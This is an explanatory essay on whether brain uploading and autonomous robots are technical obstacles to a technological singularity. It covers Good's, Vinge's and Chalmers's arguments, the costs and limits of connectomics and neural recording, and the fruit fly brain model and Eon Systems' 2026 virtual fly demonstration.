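# Brain uploading and autonomous robots as technical obstacles to a technological singularity

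## What is the singularity, and why would it need uploads or robots?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technology, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, advances so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction. A post-human era might follow, in which the most capable agents are no longer biological humans. Many accounts of how this would happen rely on two technologies. Uploading would copy a particular person's brain into a computer, aiming to transfer that person's mind. Autonomous robots would sense, decide and act in the physical world without human control. Nobody can upload a human brain today, and nobody sells a robot that can take over physical work in general. How much these limits matter depends on what "singularity" means, since the word covers at least three ideas.

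### Three ideas under one name

The oldest is the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

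Good had sketched the same idea three years before, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He suggested that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could, at greater expense, build the equivalent of a baby, and then of a baby Newton. They would teach that machine its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. His guess for the date was 1978. Robots appear in the sketch only as a product of the explosion. The main machines design them, and probably also house their "brains" and communicate with their bodies from a distance.

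In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) focused more on superhuman intelligence itself than on the loop that produces it. He argued that once such intelligence existed, human models of the future would stop working. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken of an approaching "singularity" in the 1950s, though Vinge thought he meant ordinary progress speeding up. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. Neither uploading nor robots is on the list. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

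A third idea is economic. Steve Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, describes a belief common in San Francisco's AI circles that humanoid robots will soon do all physical labour, including building more robots, and that economic growth will then become an "explosion". Robots are almost part of the definition here. This industrial explosion, in which machines build more machines, is a different process from Good's, and one could happen some years before the other.

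### Good's argument, step by step

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into an argument with premises that one can attack one at a time. He uses three grades of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

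1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after AI arrives, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after AI+ arrives, there will be AI++.
4. So, before too long, there will be AI++.

Each line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers also allows a lot of time, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades.

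The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers supports this step with a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true, each machine can build a successor that improves on it by at least the same margin, and intelligence can eventually exceed any given level. If it is false, progress can stall. For example, if a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers thinks strongly diminishing returns are unlikely, partly because small differences between human designers seem to produce large differences in what they design. This evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from a narrow range of minds.

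A technical obstacle could strike at any of the three premises, with different results.

Chalmers argues that AI will arrive because the brain is a machine, people will become able to emulate it, and an emulated brain would be AI. This emulation argument fails if copying a brain proves impossible in practice, but his premise that AI will arrive doesn't depend on it alone. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so human engineers should be able to produce it too, and machine learning is one way they might.

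The step from AI to AI+ requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Brain emulation doesn't clearly qualify, because past a certain point, improving the emulation makes it more faithful to the original brain but not more intelligent. Emulated brains might still help by running on faster hardware, working in large groups or being modified, but even a perfect upload would not complete Good's argument.

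Robots become relevant at the step to AI++, because Good's reasoning is about design and somebody still has to build what the machine designs. In the speed version of the argument, computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers, who themselves run on the computers. The first doubling therefore takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years, which would contain infinitely many doublings. Chalmers notes that physics rules out the infinity, though speed might still go far beyond the human level. But if building the new hardware adds a year to every cycle, and faster thinking does not shorten that year, ten doublings take about fourteen years and every further one takes at least another year. Construction is then a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become.

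Chalmers includes this among his defeaters. He observes that most feedback loops in nature stop for lack of resources such as energy, although he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. He also discusses "correlation obstacles", where one ability grows explosively but others don't grow with it. For example, an AI might become far better at programming but remain poor at handling physical objects. He answers that a machine doesn't need the missing ability as long as it gets better at creating systems that have it, so a clumsy AI could still design a deft robot. This seems right, but someone would have to build and test the robot, which again requires physical work.

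### What uploading is for

Writers have given uploading two quite separate jobs.

One reason for uploading is to produce machine intelligence without anybody having to understand intelligence. Good believed that the designers of an ultraintelligent machine would need to know more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) proposed avoiding this requirement by scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way. The builders would need a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment, but they would not need to know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. Part of the appeal in 2008 was that the goal looked well defined, whereas nobody had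 a clear measure of how far off AI was.

Uploading is also meant to let people take part in a world that machines would otherwise run without them. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, found it disappointing to think of living for aeons while machines explained their discoveries in baby talk. He wanted humans to become "full, unfettered players". In his story, a robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that models that layer. When the patient presses a button, the program stands in for the tissue, and the patient should notice no difference. The surgeon then makes the connection permanent, removes the dead layer and moves down to the next, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer connected to a new body. The patient can now think a thousand times faster and make copies as insurance against death. Sandberg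 and Bostrom also mention back-up copies and "digital immortality", provided people can settle their worries about identity.

In Moravec's account, a robot performs the uploading operation. Superintelligent machines already exist by then, so uploading plays no part in creating them.

The two uses also require different kinds of copy. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a mind emulation, which is detailed enough to produce the effects of a mind, from a person emulation, which reproduces one particular mind. Someone who only wants machine intelligence could presumably accept a competent mind with its owner's memories damaged, but someone hoping to survive the procedure could not.

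Both uses require an emulation, which reproduces a system's outputs through the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of detail. A simulation only has to match the outputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make something up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

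Sandberg and Bostrom also give the distinction in symbols. A system has a state x(t), which changes under some rule f as inputs I arrive, and which yields outputs through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A model with its own state X and its own rule F simulates the system if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It is an emulation if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model of a brain can't be expected to meet this standard strictly, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences at the start grow until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors only have to be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy acts as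 the original might have acted.

### What robots are for

Robots would let machines build, mine, repair and experiment without human hands. An AI system might design a better chip in an afternoon, but people would still have to mine the raw materials, build and repair the factory, and carry out the laboratory tests. Moravec's wish list for a general-purpose robot already included helping to assemble and test other robots. In Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, argues that a robot able to assemble other robots like itself is less than two years away. He is a founder talking about his own field, and the same article describes large obstacles to using robots in many commercial settings.

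The main reason for doubt is Moravec's paradox, the observation that formal reasoning is fairly easy to give to a machine, while the seeing and moving that people do without thinking are hard. These abilities look easy because nearly everyone sees and moves well. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, compares multiplying ten-digit numbers, which computers could do in the 1950s, with drawing a box round each cat in a photograph, which they could not do as well as people until the 2010s. Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had far longer to perfect the older skills. Erdil thinks this is incomplete, since basic communication is also old and computers easily beat humans at it, at least in bandwidth. He adds that the skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, and that AI does best where it can train on far more data than a person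 meets in a lifetime. On this basis he expected AI to take over much of mathematics, research and software before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

Late 2026 fits that forecast. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered an AI proof that human experts had managed to understand. A month later, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's Claude model to develop a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which specialists certified by computer within a day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Robots, meanwhile, still struggle to fold a bedsheet, according to The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact*. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that when nine leading language models controlled a simulated humanoid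 that November, all of them navigated a warehouse perfectly, but none got any laundry into the washing machine.

### Prevent, delay or reorder

An obstacle prevents a transition if every route requires the blocked step and nobody ever gets past it. Vinge described such a case. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believe, the computers of 1993 might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Hardware progress would then have levelled off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work, and no machine would ever have "woken up". The proofs of 2026 make that scenario hard to believe, at least for intellectual work.

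An obstacle delays a transition if researchers eventually overcome it, or if it is a bottleneck that slows every later step, like the year of construction in the example above. It reorders a transition if they can bypass it, so that developments come in a different order or the result takes a different form. For instance, superhuman AI might come first and then design the robots, with uploading following much later or never. That could still be a post-human era, but Moravec's patient would have no way to join it.

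The same obstacle can affect different kinds of singularity differently. If uploading never works, Good's intelligence explosion can still happen through machine learning, but Moravec's hope that people could join in by uploading would fail. If robots stay clumsy for decades, the economic explosion will have to wait, but Vinge's superhuman intelligence could already exist in a data centre. A fifty-year delay would make Vinge's forecast of 2030 wrong but would not affect Chalmers's conclusion, which allows for centuries.

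## What must be measured to copy a brain?

The robot surgeon in Moravec's story scans a living brain and writes a working program for it in the same operation. Neuroscientists have to record what neurons do while an animal is alive, then kill the animal and map how its neurons connect. This map, called the connectome, shows the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another.

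A copy needs both the connectome, which shows which neurons can influence each other, and recordings of when those neurons fire, because neither shows what the other does. Researchers have got much further with mapping the connectome than with recording the firing.

### Cutting, expanding and imaging

The brain's wiring is very fine. Zanichelli and colleagues put the width of a synapse at 200–800 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and that of the thinnest axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output, at about 50 nanometres. Some axons run from the top of the brain to the lower spine, so the images must be sharp enough to show a very thin fibre and cover enough tissue to follow its whole length. Most specialists ask for voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, 10–20 nanometres across. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*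 (2024) gives a slightly looser requirement of a few tens of nanometres.

Electron microscopes reach this resolution easily. Technicians fill the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, take it out, and stain it with heavy metals that make cell membranes visible. They then cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one, or repeatedly shave the surface of a block and image each newly exposed surface. The fastest machines scan with 91 electron beams at once and, allowing for downtime, cover 100–200 million voxels a second. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains about 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels at 10 nanometres, so twenty of these machines would need about four years at the higher speed.

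Electron microscope images show the shape of every cell, including glia, the non-neuronal cells that surround and support neurons, but they show very little chemistry. Researchers can't tell from them which types of receptor are at a synapse, or where a neuron has ion channels, the pores that let it produce electrical signals. These molecules affect how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires. The images also tend to miss gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells and are only about 2 nanometres wide.

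Expansion microscopy recovers some of this chemistry. An ordinary light microscope can't separate details closer together than about 250 nanometres, so researchers enlarge the tissue. They embed it in a gel, loosen its proteins, and add water. The gel swells and pulls the molecules apart while keeping their arrangement. After a twenty-fold expansion, 250 nanometres under the microscope corresponds to 12.5 nanometres of the original brain. Antibodies can also mark particular proteins in the same sample.

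The LICONN project used this method on mouse cortex, expanding the tissue about sixteen-fold and marking several synapse proteins and some gap junctions. It imaged roughly a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours on a standard microscope. At that speed, imaging a whole mouse brain would take one microscope about 370 years, or 75 microscopes five years, not counting tissue preparation. Seventy-five such microscopes are affordable, but nobody has solved the harder problem of expanding large pieces of brain that far without distorting them.

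X-rays are a third possibility, since they pass through much thicker tissue, so less cutting is needed. Researchers have resolved single synapses with them under special laboratory conditions. An Asia-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE plans to image a whole human brain with X-rays at a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is enough to show cells and long-range fibres but not synapses.

### Tracing and proofreading

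Software has to reconstruct neurons from the images. It lines up the slices, stacks them into a volume and assigns each voxel to a cell. *ConnectomeBench* (2025), a test of whether language models can help with this work, describes split errors, in which the software breaks one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, in which it joins parts of different neurons. Finding and correcting these errors is called proofreading, and people still do much of it by hand.

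Even rare errors add up because axons are long. A one-millimetre axon crosses 50,000 sections, each 20 nanometres thick. If the software makes an average of one tracing error per 50,000 sections, it will make at least one error on about 63% of such axons.

The first connectome needed no proofreading of this kind because people did all the tracing. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published it in 1986 for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, couldn't do the job, so they traced neurons through printed images with coloured pens. The project took 15 years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, including slicing and imaging.

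Software has reduced the human work needed to map a fruit fly's brain. An early study of the adult fly brain needed 11.2 hours of human work to trace each neuron. The FlyWire Consortium later proofread an entire female fly brain, about 140,000 neurons, in 33 person-years, or less than half an hour per neuron. Even so, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, the work involved 287 researchers in more than 76 laboratories, as well as public volunteers.

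Mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. In the mouse cortex, correcting just the local axon branches of one pyramidal neuron, a common type, takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. Researchers are therefore training software to proofread too. *Autoproof* (2025) learns directly from corrections people have made, while an earlier system, RoboEM, was trained to follow a fibre without crossing its membrane. Every correction a person makes can also help train the next program, so this cost will probably keep falling.

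### How much anyone has mapped

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. Besides the worm and the female fly brain, there is now one for a male fly's central nervous system, including the brain. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, published in September 2026, describes it as the largest brain map to date. Several teams have imaged whole larval zebrafish brains, but had not finished proofreading them when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in 2025.

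The largest mammalian samples are about one cubic millimetre. The mouse sample, from the visual cortex, contains about 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected more than 1,700 of its axons. Surgeons removed the human sample from the temporal cortex of an epilepsy patient. It contains about 16,000 cells and 150 million detected synapses, but the original release included only 104 fully proofread neurons. Reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each of these neurons.

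Zanichelli and colleagues give two figures for the human sample's share of the whole brain, 0.00007% and 0.000001%. A human brain has a volume of 1.0–1.4 million cubic millimetres, so one cubic millimetre is between 0.00007% and 0.0001% of it, and the smaller figure must be wrong. The mouse sample is about 0.2% of a mouse brain.

### The price of a mouse connectome

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse brain of about 70 million neurons. The Asimov Press essay *Building Brains on a Computer* gives the estimate as $200–300 million for imaging, another $7–21 billion for human proofreading, and up to 17 years for the whole project. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* estimates that manual proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years.

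Proofreading clearly accounts for most of the cost, though not always as much as claimed. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit developing a way to avoid proofreading, puts it at more than 95% of the total. But E11 Bio's breakdown of the Wellcome estimate also includes $400 million a year for two years of alignment and segmentation, which puts proofreading at about 86% of the total at the low end of the estimate and 95% at the high end.

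The Asimov Press essay claims that a mouse connectome could now be mapped in about five years for $100 million, at least 70 times cheaper than Wellcome's estimate. The estimate relies on expansion microscopy to make imaging easier, and on protein barcodes and a program called PATHFINDER to reduce proofreading.

A protein barcode is a label that identifies a neuron anywhere along its length. In E11 Bio's PRISM system, viruses carry the genes for 18 marker proteins into the brain, and different neurons make different combinations of them. Researchers then expand the tissue five-fold and stain it for the markers in several rounds. If an axon disappears into a damaged section and a fibre with the same combination appears on the other side, the two are probably parts of one neuron, and software can join them even across hundreds of micrometres. In a test on mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing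 was eight times more accurate with barcodes than with a single-colour label.

If each marker is either present or absent, 18 markers give 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible labels. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so many would share a label and the software would still have to consider their positions. With 25 markers, the number of possible labels rises to about 34 million. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that in a human brain about 10 million neurons, or only about one in 8,000, would then share a label with a neuron they connect to.

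Getting the genes into every neuron is harder. One promising virus, injected into the bloodstream, reaches only 5–20% of brain cells. Barcoding also requires living cells to make the proteins, so a person who wanted to be copied this way would presumably need gene therapy throughout the brain before dying.

PATHFINDER, from Google Research, is designed to reduce proofreading with software alone. It generates many possible ways to assemble fragments into neurons, and a separate model covering a larger area evaluates whether each resulting shape is plausible. A 2025 preprint reported an 84-fold increase in proofreading throughput on high-quality electron microscope images. The Asimov Press essay gives the speed as about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour.

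These numbers allow a rough check of the $100 million claim. A mouse brain contains about 500 billion cubic micrometres, so proofreading one at PATHFINDER's speed would take about 7.4 million hours. If those are hours of human work at $10 each, the cost would be $74 million. Dividing Wellcome's $7–21 billion proofreading estimate by 84 gives $83–250 million. Proofreading would therefore use most of the budget or exceed it, and imaging at Wellcome's prices would cost two or three times the budget.

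The $100 million figure holds only if PATHFINDER's gain carries over to a whole brain and imaging becomes much cheaper. Expansion microscopy might provide cheaper imaging, but PATHFINDER's result came from electron microscope images, and nobody has yet shown both savings together at scale. On this evidence, several hundred million dollars seems plausible, and $100 million is better read as a target.

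### From a mouse to a person

At the recent zebrafish price of $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To do it for $1 billion, the price would have to fall 8,600-fold, to about 1.2 cents per neuron. It fell about 165-fold between the first worm connectome and the recent zebrafish work.

Even the optimistic estimate for a mouse brain implies a cost of about $1.40 per neuron, or some $120 billion for a human brain. This is probably too low, because the amount of imaging depends on volume, and a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain but only 1,200 times as many neurons. Scaling by volume gives $240 billion.

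Better AI alone would not close the gap. Even if proofreading were free, imaging a human brain at Wellcome's prices would cost $480–720 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that finishing the imaging within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. As software takes over the tracing, the physical work of cutting, staining and imaging tissue becomes the bottleneck.

At a resolution of 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel, images of a mouse brain would take up about 1 exabyte of storage, or a million terabytes. Images of a human brain would take up 2–2.8 zettabytes, or 2,000–2,800 exabytes. Google Research, using a lower figure of up to one zettabyte, considered storing that much data beyond existing technology.

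One compression method shrinks electron microscope data by up to 128 times without making the neurons harder to trace. At that ratio, a scan of a human brain would take up about 16–22 exabytes. The largest data centres already hold several exabytes, so storage would be expensive but is unlikely to be the hardest step. Compressing the only record of a brain carries some risk, though, because nobody yet knows which details an emulation needs.

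### Recording living neurons

To record brain function, researchers have to detect spikes, the brief electrical pulses that most neurons use to send signals. Each of the three main methods involves an important tradeoff.

Calcium imaging covers the most neurons. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so researchers add a gene for a protein that glows when it binds calcium, and film the brain through a window in the skull. They have filmed up to about a million neurons at once in the mouse cortex, but at only two frames a second. The glow of one widely used protein also takes about 150 milliseconds to fall by half. A neuron may fire several times in that period, and the spikes blur together.

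Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond directly to the voltage across a neuron's membrane. It can show individual spikes and smaller voltage changes that don't lead to a spike. But its signal is much weaker, and the bright light it often requires damages cells, so most sessions last only minutes. In one larval zebrafish, researchers recorded 25,000–33,000 neurons, a quarter to a third of the brain, at more than 200 frames a second.

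Electrodes time spikes to the millisecond but pick up only nearby neurons, typically hundreds to a few thousand at once. They are the only way to record single neurons in living people, because optical methods require genetic modification. During brain operations, surgeons have recorded up to about 100 neurons at once from a single probe, for 10–20 minutes. Functional MRI covers the whole human brain without surgery, but it measures blood oxygen and averages over tens of thousands of neurons in each cubic millimetre.

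The table compares wiring and recording for five species. The figures come mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues, and the storage column assumes 10-nanometre voxels.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Widest recording of single neurons | Storage for the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete, in several animals | About half the neurons | 4–12 terabytes |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished in 2025 | About 80% of the brain, roughly once a second | About 160 terabytes |
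| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete, in both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons | About 80 terabytes |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million neurons, twice a second | About 1 exabyte |
| Human | About 86 billion | Less than 0.0001% of the brain | About 100 neurons per probe | 2–2.8 zettabytes |

Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while resolving single spikes. In the worm, only a few neurons are thought to spike, so the main problem is recording enough neurons at once. In the zebrafish, the problem is mostly speed, because calcium imaging is about a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons.

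All these methods track electrical activity, directly or indirectly, and miss most of the brain's chemical signals. Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that change how groups of neurons respond, sometimes for hours. Researchers have reliable sensors for only about 12–15 neuromodulators, but they have found 500–850 peptides in the mouse brain, roughly half of which are classical signalling peptides.

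Researchers stimulated individual neurons in the worm C. elegans with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the connectome, the map of connections between neurons, did not predict, because neurons also released chemicals outside their synapses. If a connectome is misleading in an animal with 300 neurons, it is unlikely to be sufficient for a person. Researchers also have a poor understanding of how much glia contribute to the brain's computations, so nobody can say whether an emulation could safely leave them out.

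### Dead tissue and living brains

A fixed brain does not change while it is being imaged, so a laboratory can divide it into slabs, image them on many microscopes at once, and add more microscopes to finish sooner. Mapping a human connectome would be an enormous project, but no known physical law rules it out.

A living brain can't be divided up or paused, so capturing how its neurons act together requires recording them all at once, without causing enough damage to change what is being measured. Light scatters in tissue, so even the deepest-reaching method of imaging single neurons reaches only about 1–1.3 millimetres, while a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. Stronger light heats the tissue, and electrodes dense enough to reach every neuron would destroy much of it. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that complete recordings of a human brain at single-neuron resolution are "permanently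 out of reach". This may be too strong, since they also discuss tiny implants that would communicate by ultrasound, but nobody has shown that those could work throughout a brain.

Researchers would get round this by inferring function from structure. They would record neural activity in small animals, map the same animals' brains, learn how a neuron's shape, connections and molecules determine its behaviour, and apply what they learned to a larger brain that they had only mapped. One team has recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish for two hours and is mapping the wiring of that same fish. The mouse cortex project filmed about 75,000 neurons for nearly 20 hours before mapping the tissue.

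Inferring how neurons behave from a map of their structure and connections is an unsolved problem called the structure-to-function gap. If researchers solve it, a human emulation may not require a complete recording of a human brain's activity, and the limits on recording will only have delayed uploading. Otherwise, those limits could prevent uploading altogether.

### Is measurement the real limit?

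A 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick argues that measurement, more than computing power, limits how faithful a digital brain can be. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, the review proposes a "measurement-defined emulation scale" that rates a model by how much biological data constrains it rather than by how many neurons a computer can simulate.

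In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated a network of 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. But they had to estimate its wiring from an MRI scan, whose resolution, according to Asimov Press, was a million times coarser than the width of a cell. They also gave each neuron an average of only 600 synapses, five to ten times too few. A larger computer would have allowed more synapses, but the researchers would still have lacked the data to place them correctly.

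Part of the review's argument does not apply to uploading. The review is about digital twins, models of particular living people that change as new measurements arrive, so the brain has to be measured repeatedly. Electron microscopy is poorly suited to this because it generally needs chemically preserved tissue. Someone who wanted to be uploaded could accept a single scan after death, and the copy would only need to match the brain at the time of that scan.

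The review's practical proposal is less helpful for uploading. It would combine detailed maps of small samples with statistics about typical wiring and MRI scans of the individual. The resulting model could be very useful for testing treatments, but most of its synapses would be guesses. Most neuroscientists believe that a person's memories depend on which particular synapses are strong. If they are right, the model would not contain those memories, and although it might still become a working mind, it would not be the mind of the person scanned.

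## Can a copied brain be run and tested?

To turn a connectome into a running model, researchers have to add rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs, then put numbers into those rules. Nobody has measured most of these numbers for any whole brain, so modellers borrow them, guess them or adjust them until the output looks right. A model built this way could move like an animal without working the way the animal's brain does.

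### From a wiring map to a running model

A common choice of rule is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which treats a whole cell as a single point with one voltage. Inputs push the voltage up or down, and between inputs it leaks back towards a resting value. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the voltage resets. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, applied this rule to the brain of an adult fruit fly. Every neuron in their model follows two equations:

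dv/dt = (V₀ − v + g) / T,  dg/dt = −g / τ.

Here v is the neuron's voltage and V₀ is its resting voltage. T sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. The combined push from recent inputs is g, which fades at a rate set by τ. When another neuron fires, its signal arrives 1.8 milliseconds later and changes g by

Δg = s × n × W,

where n is the number of synapses between the two cells, s is +1 if the sender excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is the effect of one synapse.

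| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses per connection, n | Different for each pair of neurons | Counted in images of one fly's brain |
| Sign, s | +1 or −1 | Predicted from the same images by software |
| Resting voltage, V₀ | −52 millivolts | Earlier fly research, same for all neurons |
| Firing threshold | −45 millivolts | Earlier fly research, same for all neurons |
| Leak time, T | 20 milliseconds | Earlier fly research, same for all neurons |
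| Fading time of inputs, τ | 5 milliseconds | Earlier fly research, same for all neurons |
| Pause after a spike | 2.2 milliseconds | Earlier fly research, same for all neurons |
| Effect of one synapse, W | 0.275 millivolts | Chosen by the modellers |

Only the synapse counts are measurements of the particular fly, and they show how many contacts two cells share but not how strong each contact is.

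These values determine how easily a signal spreads. According to the equations, when a single spike from another neuron reaches a neuron at rest, the voltage peaks about 9 milliseconds later, at 16% of the initial push. The threshold for firing is 7 millivolts above rest, so the spike would have to arrive through about 162 synapses to make the neuron fire by itself. Weaker connections can make it fire only when many signals arrive close together.

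Neurons have long branches, and a signal that arrives at the tip of a branch may weaken or combine with others before it reaches the cell body. A multi-compartment model divides each neuron into short pieces with their own voltages and lets current flow between neighbouring pieces. It often adds Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which track how ion channels open and close. Such a model can reproduce behaviour that a model treating each neuron as a single point can't. But its builders need to know which channels each piece contains and how many, and electron microscope images don't show that, so they have to guess more numbers when they make the model more detailed.

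### What the fruit fly model got right

The model covers 127,400 neurons because Shiu and colleagues used a release that predates the finished FlyWire map. Later accounts often give 140,000, which is the size of the finished map.

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. The researchers tested this feeding response first. They made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire at 10 to 200 spikes a second and followed the activity through the model. At the lowest rate 45 neurons responded, and at the highest 455 did, including MN9.

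MN9's response proves little by itself, because the researchers had chosen W so that sugar would drive MN9 to about 80% of its maximum. But the response does depend on the fly's wiring. Sugar activated MN9 in all 100 runs with the real connection strengths, and in only 1 of 100 runs when the researchers shuffled them at random.

The researchers then checked the model against live flies engineered so that light would switch on one type of neuron at a time. They tested 106 types from the brain's feeding region. The model predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and 10 of them made the flies lift the proboscis. Of the 95 types it predicted would do nothing, four had an effect. This is 95% accuracy, but a model that always predicted "no movement" would have scored 87%, since only 14 types had any effect. Finding 10 of those 14 with a single false alarm is more impressive.

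Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% agreed with experiments. Without the screen of 106 types, the figure was 84%.

The best evidence is a prediction that contradicted what researchers had thought, which was that a little-understood group of taste neurons, named after the receptor Ir94e, attracted flies to food. In the model, which nobody had adjusted to produce this result, these neurons suppressed MN9, though too weakly to block the response to strong sugar. In live flies, activating them stopped the proboscis from extending to weak sugar but not to strong sugar.

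Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. In a real brain, a cell may act by inhibiting a second cell that was holding back a third. The model missed a cell type called Phantom, which probably works this way. It also missed Usnea, which seems to signal with neuropeptides, chemicals that the model leaves out. Shiu and colleagues also assumed that glutamate, a common signalling chemical, always inhibits fly neurons. When they made it excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the screen's false positive rate rose from 1% to 16%.

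A model built from the brain's wiring and a few shared constants can predict which cells take part in a simple reflex. The researchers don't trust the model's absolute firing rates, and they tested it only on feeding and grooming.

### The fly "upload" of March 2026

On 7 March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that this was the first time a complete brain emulation had driven several behaviours. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, went further and wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

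Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published three days after the video, describes a system made mostly by combining existing parts. The brain was the 2024 model, whose lead author, Philip Shiu, now works at Eon. The body was NeuroMechFly, a published virtual fly with 87 joints, built from an X-ray scan of a real fly.

The brain model and the simulated body run in a loop. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds. Software reads the activity of a few output neurons, most of which are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the legs. The software converts this activity into commands for the body, which moves for 15 milliseconds, changing what the fly senses.

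| Behaviour in the demonstration | What the brain model supplied | What engineers added |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Activity of one type of descending neuron, read as forward speed | Controllers trained to imitate real flies, which moved the legs |
| Turning | Activity of two types of descending neuron | A hand-chosen conversion from activity to turning |
| Grooming | Activity spreading from touch neurons in the antennae to descending neurons | Virtual dust, and a controller that performed the movement |
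| Feeding | Activity spreading from sugar neurons to MN9 | A conversion from MN9's activity to eating |
| Seeing | Activity copied in from a separate model of the fly's visual system | Almost no link to behaviour |

Eon Systems calls the visual activity "somewhat decorative" and says the conversions between brain and body were "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand". The demonstration also used only a handful of descending neurons, out of the more than 1,000 in a real fly.

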